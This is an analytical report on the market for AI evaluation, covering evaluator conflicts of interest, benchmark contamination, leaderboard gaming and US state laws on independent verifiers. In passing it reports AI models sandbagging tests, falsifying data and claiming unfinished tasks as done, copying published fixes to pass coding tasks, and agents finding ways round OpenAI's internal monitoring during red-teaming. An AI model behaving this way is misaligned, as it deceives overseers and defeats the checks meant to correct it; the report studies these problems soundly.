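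A developer can also remove an evaluator from the market by buying it or hiring its staff. OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, which made evaluation software, in April 2025. Anthropic hired Humanloop's team that August. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find security flaws in their AI applications. These firms made tools and didn't certify models, so the public lost no independent ratings. But the deals show that selling a testing company to a developer can be a good business plan, which gives founders a reason not to offend possible buyers.

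Goodfire has ties to two competing developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI became a client in November 2026. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down. Public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds its shares or has any say in the company.

### Paying for the test, or practising on it

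Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding that day. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, later said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of o3. He conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

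OpenAI could see most of the questions and answers in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, apart from a set that Epoch held back for checking, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, below the score OpenAI had reported. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested.

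OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems isn't evidence that it trained on them, but a developer that has a test can benefit without training on it. For example, it can run ten versions of a model and release the one that scores highest. OpenAI's competitors couldn't do this with FrontierMath. Epoch has since adopted a policy of disclosing industry sponsorship, which lets readers take the advantage into account but doesn't remove it.

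Developers can influence tests in milder ways. Anthropic funds outside researchers to create benchmarks of how AI affects users' wellbeing, and advises them on how to make the tests rigorous. Its staff know a lot about how people use chatbots, so the advice may well improve the tests. But if most researchers in a new field follow one company's guidance, they may overlook the same problems the company does.

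On Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, the most important advantage for developers was private testing. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million contests between 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models in the months before it released Llama 4. Developers could keep the scores of the versions they didn't release off the public ranking.

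Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model inflates ratings in the same way as ratings shopping, even when the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten identical models and each receives 3,000 votes against an evenly matched opponent. Chance alone will typically move each rating up or down by about 6 points. On average, the highest of the ten will be about 10 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 13. In March 2026, only 8 points separated the top two developers on Arena. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model and got ratings 17 points apart.

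A lucky score advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. If the chosen model keeps its first 3,000 votes and receives 30,000 more, a 10-point bonus falls to less than 1. A developer can gain a more lasting advantage by learning what Arena's voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. They also trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. A large share of Arena data raised the model's win rate on Arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, with no matching gain on a general knowledge exam.

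Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its private testing was open to any developer. It declined to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not use them, but agreed to change how it chose which models to show to voters. Several of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on Arena. That gave them a motive to complain and first-hand knowledge of how the system treated smaller companies.

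Meta's launch of Llama 4 supports the concern that developers can influence their ratings. Meta advertised second place on Arena, but it had earned that rank with an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. The released version later ranked 32nd. Arena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Arena says that companies can't buy a place in its public ranking. Even if that is true, Arena now sells developers analysis that shows what voters prefer, and a developer can use this to climb the ranking without Arena changing any scores.

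### Staff who move between the two sides

Few people know how to test a frontier model for deception, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. The standard also includes a checklist for evaluators to publish with their reports. METR used AEF-1 for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI.

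*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the rules have obvious gaps. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

Some evaluators have worked for, or discussed jobs with, the developers they assess. One evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but could correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Someone who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested one of OpenAI's models.

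The first example is less damaging than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report. The checklist didn't require METR to disclose this information, so a less scrupulous evaluator could have followed it and kept quiet.

Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for allowing a competitor to control an evaluator. It bars control by the developer being evaluated, but only requires the evaluator to disclose a stake held by that developer's competitor. His example is Goodfire, which has received investment from Anthropic. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. Experts with ties to a rival product's maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

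Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, is also a major donor to organisations working on AI safety. A donor with shares in a developer gains if the developer gets a clean report, but may want evaluators to be harsh if they fear AI catastrophe. Readers need to know about the shares in either case. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed.

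After his first post, about Forum members' ties to the industry, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He replied in a second post on 3 December. Most of the gaps he describes would be easy to close by adding questions to a form about the past four years, pending job offers and donors' investments. Barring everyone with a recent tie would be much harder, because so few people do this work.

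Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations captured. His examples show undisclosed or poorly disclosed interests, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding because of them. Some evidence points the other way. Apollo Research reported in late 2025 that a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately underperformed on tests, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data and pretended to have finished tasks. OpenAI still invited Apollo back a year later. But we can't observe any findings that evaluators softened, or any evaluators that developers never invited.

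AEF-1 can do little about an evaluator's hope of being invited back, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges. An evaluator can have that hope without any payment, shareholding or job offer to disclose. OpenAI's agreements include rules on conflicts and cool-off periods, but OpenAI still decides which evaluators to invite back.

### Is inside access worth the loss of distance?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before the public can use it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may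 not carry over to ordinary use.

Apollo would benefit from the arrangement it recommends, but METR has produced good evidence for it. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, describes three weeks of testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid the system. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began. Questioning a released model could not have revealed this gap. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models.

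Inspectors who work inside a company can also start to see things its way. American bank supervisors have long kept staff in the offices of the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that examiners were too deferential to the banks. These examiners worked for a public authority and the banks couldn't dismiss them, so their deference didn't depend on fees or the fear of losing access.

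Transluce's staff will probably not become loyal to OpenAI in six weeks, though they will also have less time to learn how it works. Accenture's teams may spend five years at Anthropic. By the end they should understand the company much better, but they will also find it harder to write a report that their colleagues there would resent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access achieves little if developers ignore the findings. An evaluator that finds a serious fault can publish what its contract allows and complain to the board, but under these agreements the developer still decides whether to stop.

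## Does a dominant test hold back better ones?

An evaluator can be honest and independent and still keep using an outdated test. How soon it builds a better one depends on what it would gain and whether a rival might build one first.

### What a leading evaluator gains from a better test

Kenneth Arrow explained in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962) why a monopolist may gain less from an invention than a newcomer would. Suppose a leaderboard company earns $10 million a year, and a better test would raise this to $12 million. The company would gain only $2 million a year, because the other $10 million would replace income it already has. A newcomer that took over the market with the same test would gain the full $12 million. If the test cost $3 million a year, only the newcomer would build it. Economists call this the replacement effect.

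The incumbent has more reason to build the test if it expects a rival to build it otherwise. Suppose the rival's launch would cut the incumbent's income to $4 million a year. Building the test first is then worth 12 − 4 = $8 million a year, well above the cost. The replacement effect is therefore strongest when it is hardest for rivals to enter.

Secure income can also pay for research. An evaluator that has to match a rival's prices may cut work on new tests first, since customers won't notice the cut for a year or more. Joseph Schumpeter made the general argument in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), which defends large firms as a source of innovation.

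*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models this argument for benchmarks. Regulators, customers and rival developers all use a good benchmark's scores, so its producer captures only a share of the value it creates and invests too little. For example, suppose spending I million dollars on a benchmark creates 4√I million dollars of value. Society gains most if the producer spends $4 million. A producer that captures half the value will spend only $1 million, and one that captures a quarter will spend $250,000. If competition reduces the producer's share, it also reduces investment in the test.

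Esposito and Zhang expect replacement tests to become more expensive as AI improves, because only questions near the limit of the best models' abilities can tell those models apart, and few experts can write them. Their evidence comes from micro1, which recruits professionals for AI work. These professionals earn more per hour there than in their main jobs, and the premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Since micro1 sells expert labour, it benefits when people believe experts are scarce. The pay data also can't show whether a dominant evaluator would spend its extra income on such experts.

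### How Scale AI repaired its own test

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale and its partner Reflection AI reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together about two-thirds of the total. In 141 cases, the main fault was that the automated tests required something the instructions never mentioned.

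The old set-up also let AI agents cheat. One leading model copied published fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. When the researchers blocked the site, only 237 of those results held up.

The expert review took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would be about $60,000, excluding the cost of running the models and paying Scale's own staff. An incumbent that already has the tasks and software can therefore repair a test cheaply.

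Scale also had reason to worry about rivals. OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and another group was repairing 102 of them for its own version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. The threat of replacement may have prompted Scale to make its own repair, though it might have done so anyway.

The repaired benchmark is more accurate but leaves little room to measure further progress. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). Scale also released a harder set of 51 tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9% to 98%, but with so few tasks, each one moves a score by about two points. Dan and colleagues argue that the full benchmark is still useful for comparing models below the frontier. A customer choosing a cheaper model would probably agree, but someone tracking the most capable models needs a different test.

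### Training for the test

Developers have the most to gain from training for a test that many customers watch. They can train a model on similar problems, which raises its score more than its ability. Test questions and answers can also enter the training data, a problem called leakage or contamination.

The clearest recent case of leakage involves Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four "base" models on 20 benchmarks. Base models have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet had the further training that makes a chatbot. Each model received a few solved examples and a question, and could keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, and in one case reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

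ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their official solutions, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows each model's average score before and after the researchers counted every answer to a leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
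| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without seeing them first. The results also don't show whether anyone deliberately put the questions into the training data. Popular tests appear all over the internet, but popularity alone can't explain the pattern, because HellaSwag, another old and widely used benchmark, showed no leaks in any of the four models.

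Newer tests have similar problems. Terminal-Bench, the most widely reported coding benchmark in the *SLR-Eval* survey, has grading rules that agents are not supposed to see. In one task, agents must write a harmony in the style of Bach without being told how high or low each voice may go. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges that the hidden tests check. It stated such hidden rules while working on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

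Leaked test questions don't always change model rankings much. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 older public models on original test questions and on reworded versions that measured the same skill. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. Leaks had raised the models' scores by similar amounts.

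Their simulation suggests that some models would need an advantage of about 16 percentage points from leakage before the ranking changed much. ERNIE lost about 15 points more than DeepSeek when the researchers removed credit for leaked questions, although the two studies measured the effect differently. Even when leaks don't change the ranking, they mislead anyone who relies on the score itself, such as a hospital that will use a model only if it answers 90% of medical questions correctly.

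### What secret questions can and can't fix

A fixed public test distorts training even if none of its questions leak, because a developer that knows which skills count has little reason to work on the others. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proves that an evaluator using a fixed, published set of tasks can't guarantee that developers will work on skills outside it. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a secret pool, a developer has to prepare for whatever it thinks might come up, which could include skills the evaluator doesn't yet know how to test.

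The advantage fades as developers see more of the pool. Suppose 100 kinds of task matter and a leaderboard uses ten of them each month. After ten months, the paper's upper limit on the harm from narrow training has reached half its maximum. With only two kinds a month, it would have reached a sixth of its maximum, but the scores would be much less reliable. If a model's results typically vary by 20 points between kinds of task, chance would move its monthly average by about 14 points with two kinds and 6 with ten.

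In this model, the evaluator solves the problem by continually adding new kinds of task. Replacing leaked questions with similar ones is not enough, because developers would still know which skills to train. Scale corrected the questions in SWE-Bench Pro but kept the same kind of test.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates what happens when an evaluator withholds its questions. The simulation has six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of users. Each of its 40 rounds represents a month, in which developers divide their budgets, the evaluator scores their models, and users, the regulator and funders respond. In one version, the developers, regulator and funders follow fixed rules, and in the other, language models make their decisions.

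The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of users who need the skills it covers. When language models made the decisions, replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed this gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. When decisions followed fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine.

The gap can widen because private questions may test a slightly different mix of skills than the benchmark's description suggests. For example, if a medical benchmark is meant to weight knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, a model that scores 60 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning should get 67 overall. If the private questions weight the two skills equally, it gets 70, although it is no more useful to a doctor.

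Much of this result follows from the simulation's design, which represents secrecy mainly as a change in the weight of each skill. In the version with fixed rules, the change in scoring accounted for 93% to 96% of the effect, and changes in how developers trained their models accounted for very little. The simulation is therefore weak evidence on whether secrecy makes developers train more broadly, but it does identify a risk that owners of private tests should check for.

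In an appendix, the simulated evaluator can earn money from the developers it ranks, who can pay to enter several versions of a model and to learn early how new benchmarks will be scored. Concentration among the AI developers rose by about 410 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in 30 runs with fixed rules, but fell by about 290 points in two runs with language models. The rise could easily be due to chance, and two runs are too few to establish a fall. The simulation has only one evaluator, so these figures can't show what happens to competition between evaluators. The researchers offer all their results as hypotheses to test, not as predictions.

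### Open tests and private owners

Esposito and Zhang describe an open benchmark as a public good because one person's use doesn't stop anyone else from using it. This is only partly true, since heavy use makes leaks more likely and makes the test less useful. But anyone can rerun an open test and question how an evaluator ran it. That matters because small choices in the wording of a prompt can change the score, as *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out.

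Private tests are less likely to leak and harder to copy, so their owners can charge for access and choose which models to test. In the investment example above, this would let the owner keep more of the value it creates and spend more on the test. It would also give the owner power over developers that need a score to show their customers.

Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public, as with the agent leaderboard HAL. If Scale had kept the tasks private, it would also have had less reason to fix the faults.

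The owners may also have conflicts of interest. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) warn that companies with private tests often do business with the AI labs they rate. They expect a company's human graders to prefer models trained on data from that company, because the graders' tastes shape both the data and the ratings. This could happen even if the graders were honest and didn't know which model had written an answer.

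Keeping a test secret also doesn't prevent other causes of inflated scores. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that an agent can find answers while taking a test, as when a model copied fixes from GitHub. A score can also be hard to interpret if the evaluator doesn't report what software it used or how hard it tried to get the model's best performance.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions secret while publishing what it measures and the evidence that it works. The College Board does this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam, publishing studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps its face recognition test data secret but publishes its procedures and detailed results. By contrast, Scale keeps the questions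 for its SEAL leaderboards secret and discloses only broad categories of task.

Esposito and Zhang favour the same combination of secret questions and open procedures. This should preserve the test while letting outsiders challenge its design, but outsiders still have to trust the owner about the questions themselves. It is easier to trust a government institute that sells nothing to the companies it tests than a supplier of training data.

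### When evaluators share a blind spot

A second evaluator gives little extra protection if it uses the same tests as the first. Suppose two evaluators each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they use the same tests and therefore make the same errors, both miss it 20% of the time. If they make the same errors in half of all cases and independent errors in the rest, both miss it 12% of the time.

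Sharing a public test suite has a hidden drawback. In the earlier cost example, two evaluators shared a suite and avoided paying $2 million for a second one. The second evaluator could still notice if the first had run the tests badly, but it would miss every flaw that the tests can't detect.

SWE-bench Verified contained errors that every evaluator using it would have repeated, so agreement between their scores was not evidence that the scores were right. In one problem, the automated tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI found in its audit that many correct solutions failed because they used a different name or structure.

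The people who check a test can miss the same faults too. Three engineers reviewed each of the 1,699 problems that OpenAI considered for SWE-bench Verified. Suppose each engineer independently missed 20% of faults, and one objection was enough to exclude a problem. All three would then miss 0.8% of faults, so on average at most 14 faulty problems would get through. OpenAI later found about 82 in the part of the test it re-examined. Either the engineers missed far more than 20% of the faults or they tended to miss the same ones, perhaps because some faults are hard to see until a capable model fails the problem.

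### The risks that few tests cover

Social effects are among the least reported subjects in AI evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The researchers looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, and scored each from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result).

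Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside sources averaged 2.64. The comparison favors outside sources because the researchers found many of them by searching for studies of these subjects. Developers' reports still have large gaps. Only about 8% mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

Concentration among evaluators doesn't explain most of these gaps well. The developers that Baack and colleagues studied highlighted 231 benchmarks in 2025, so there was room for new tests. Outside researchers already publish detailed work on bias, and no dominant evaluator stops them. But they can't measure the energy a company used or the wages it paid its data labelers unless the company discloses them. Developers told researchers that good methods for evaluating privacy are lacking.

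Weak demand explains more than a dominant test does. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work for model developers, and one said companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Tests for offensive content get more attention because companies fear embarrassment. Companies were able to report environmental impacts in earlier years, so the decline in reporting suggests their priorities changed. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but the motives fit the pattern in the reports.

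Concentration on one index can further weaken the already weak demand for other tests. If the index that most customers read leaves out bias or privacy, a developer gains little from doing well on them, even if good tests for them exist. Outside researchers also focus on popular American and, to a lesser extent, Chinese models, so users of less popular models have fewer independent results to consult.

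Frontier safety is different because so few evaluators have inside access. If they overlook a serious risk outside their usual subjects of weapons, cyberattacks and deception, there may be nobody else with enough access to find it.

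## Which rules could keep a concentrated market honest?

When only a few evaluators can examine a developer's unreleased models, a dissatisfied customer has few alternatives. Governments can try to make up for the lack of competition with rules, which differ in who selects the evaluator, who pays it, how many evaluators may enter the market and what happens to one that does poor work. Four American states passed laws on independent AI evaluation between April and September 2026, but none takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

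### Licensed private regulators

Several of these laws draw on the idea of regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark set out in "Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance" (2023). Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, a government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private organisations to achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for clients and choose their own methods. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

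Supporters of laws that require AI developers to hire outside verifiers argue that legislators know less about frontier systems than the developers do, and that the technology changes faster than statutes. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) add in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that most safety expertise is now inside the AI companies, and they expect the requirement to create a separate profession of verifiers. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for such laws.

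The government can judge private regulators by results only if bad outcomes are common enough to compare. With self-driving cars, it could compare injuries per million miles among the clients of two regulators. Catastrophes are too rare for that. If a lax regulator's clients had a 1% chance of causing one each year, and a strict regulator's clients had a 0.1% chance, the lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods instead, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to delegate.

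### What the American laws and bills require

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own safety plan, but doesn't have to judge whether the plan would prevent a disaster.

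Under the act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The rule would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic if Anthropic still holds the Goodfire shares it bought in 2025. It may not bar Accenture, Anthropic's customer and business partner, because the act doesn't define a financial interest. Auditors may also be scarce. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the act relies on a profession that doesn't yet exist.

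The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a voluntary pilot, ending on 31 March 2031, in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own way of measuring it, so two approved IVOs could set different standards, and a developer could choose the less strict one.

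According to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026), a developer sued over an injury or property damage can show the court that an IVO had verified its model. It can't use this evidence against the state, or if it misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. The state can revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This comes close to Hadfield's idea of judging private regulators by results. But the state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, about 15 months after the law takes effect, and few harms are likely to have come to light by then.

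California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. Kalkar and colleagues, whose survey of legislation runs to October, also report that California enacted the bill. An AI Frontiers essay from August 2026, *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, had reported that it failed.

The essay describes an earlier version of the bill, in which the state attorney general would have accredited private bodies and a developer with their certificate would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the drafts, shows that legislators removed both provisions. Under the law they passed, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A state agency must publish criteria for IVOs by the start of 2028, but no company has to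 hire one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

The most demanding proposal is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would require each "very large" developer to hire a licensed IVO. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter on AI policy, that means a company with more than $5 billion in revenue that has spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. LegiScan lists the bill as pending in committee.

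Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, The Next Web reported. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act under the bill only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator that missed such a risk would have no licence to lose, so it would face little beyond damage to its reputation.

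The table compares the measures that had reached a legislature.

| Law or bill | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | How many may enter | What can happen to a lax evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Developer | Developer | Any competent auditor without a financial interest | It has no licence to lose |
| Connecticut pilot | Developer, if it takes part | Probably the developer | Five | State revokes its approval |
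| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an IVO | Developer, at market rates | No cap | State ends its designation |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer | Licensed IVOs | Government revokes its licence |

Ohio legislators introduced a bill in December 2025 that, as Kalkar and colleagues note, would let the state revoke an independent verification organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete. This unusual rule would give even an evaluator with no rivals a reason to replace an old test.

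### How licensing affects concentration

Licensing rules can let competitors into a market or keep them out. OSHA ended a duopoly in electrical testing by setting out how any laboratory could gain recognition, but the SEC's recognition rules helped keep the credit rating market concentrated in three agencies.

Connecticut's cap of five IVOs guarantees a concentrated market within the pilot. Even if all five shared the work equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 5 × 20² = 2,000, above the official threshold of 1,800. Other evaluators could still work in the state, but their clients wouldn't get the same benefit in court. The cap is practical, though, because the department running the pilot has to supervise every IVO within its existing budget.

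The FRONTIER Act could produce a similar result without a cap, because it creates so few buyers. Suppose six developers meet its definition and each hires one IVO. At most six IVOs can have a client, however many hold licences. If three developers choose the same firm and the other three each choose a different one, the index is about 3,330.

The bill's hiring deadline could favour the first firm to be licensed. Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the government licenses the first one that has room for a client. If few others had qualified by then, developers would have few to choose from, and the first IVO would learn how several companies' systems work before its rivals did. The bill also lets IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment, so a small specialist could test for deception while a large consulting firm signed the report. This would keep small evaluators in business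 but make them depend on large firms for work.

The threat of losing a licence could make up for customers' reluctance to leave a well-known certifier. In the earlier example based on Strausz's formula, a monopolist that kept 80% of its customers after a scandal needed a discount factor of at least 0.75 to stay honest. If a regulator reliably withdrew the monopolist's licence after a scandal, the monopolist would lose all its customers, and the threshold would fall to 0.375.

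The threat of revoking a licence works only if the regulator can carry it out. If one of five equal IVOs loses its licence, each of the other four has to take on 25% more work. If there are only two, the remaining one has to double in size, probably within months. OSHA faced this problem with Underwriters Laboratories. A very low cap on the number of IVOs would therefore protect them from the main penalty for careless work.

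### Auditors that polluters couldn't choose

Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on what the evaluator finds, but a developer can still replace an evaluator whose report it dislikes. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the account for ten years. A harsh report in the first year leaves that year's fee unchanged but puts the other $9 million at risk.

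Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a way to remove this incentive in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). In Gujarat, India, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors needed the regulator's approval, but each factory chose and paid its own.

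The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

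Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the difference came from the incentives rather than the people. Factories under the new rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

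The experiment shows that licensing alone may achieve little, since Gujarat's auditors already had official approval. But it changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeated readings. Random assignment also requires several evaluators that can do the same job. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model for deception.

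Repeating some tests would help even if the market had only one evaluator. Suppose a false report is worth $1 million to the evaluator and has a 1% chance of being discovered. The evaluator will be honest only if it would lose at least $100 million when caught. If a second team repeats one test in five and always recognises a false result, a loss of $5 million would be enough. Repeating an AI evaluation is hard because the developer may have updated the model, and two careful teams can get different results from different software. The second team would need the same version of the model and full records of the first test.

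### A common fund for AI evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. The law would require developers to pay into a common fund, with fees scaled to the complexity of their models. One public or non-profit body would decide which IVOs are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, choose an IVO for each job and pay it.

IVOs would compete by submitting plans that state what they would test, how, and what access they need. A committee would first reject plans that fall short on expertise or security, then compare prices among the rest. If several IVOs qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a skill, but couldn't pick the replacement.

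The IVO would receive its fee in stages, for example when it finished collecting data and when it delivered its report. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable finding or for finding more faults. If a quality review found its conclusions unsupported, it would have to redo the work at its own expense, and it could lose its status after repeated failures. Part of the fund would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither developers nor the original evaluator could block. Another part would help new evaluators enter the market.

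Kalkar and colleagues draw on five existing institutions, but none closely matches their proposal. American companies, for example, pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million, but the board depends on Meta to add more. The Gujarat experiment provides better evidence for the proposal because it took both the choice and the payment of auditors away from the factory.

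The fund would also concentrate power in its administrator, which would buy all the compulsory evaluations. IVOs would have less reason to please developers but more reason to please the administrator, for example by using its preferred methods. The administrator's selection criteria, which include experience and security, would tend to favour established firms. Grants for newcomers and fixed terms for committee members would reduce these problems but not remove them.

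### The case for letting sellers pay

Not all economists think that buyers should pay for certification instead of sellers. In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare a certifier paid by sellers with one paid by buyers and conclude that buyers learn more when sellers pay.

Suppose a good product is worth 10 to a buyer and a bad one is worth 2. If sellers can buy an honest certificate at a suitable price, only those with good products buy one. Buyers then know that a product without a certificate is bad, so the certifier has informed them about every product, including those it never tested.

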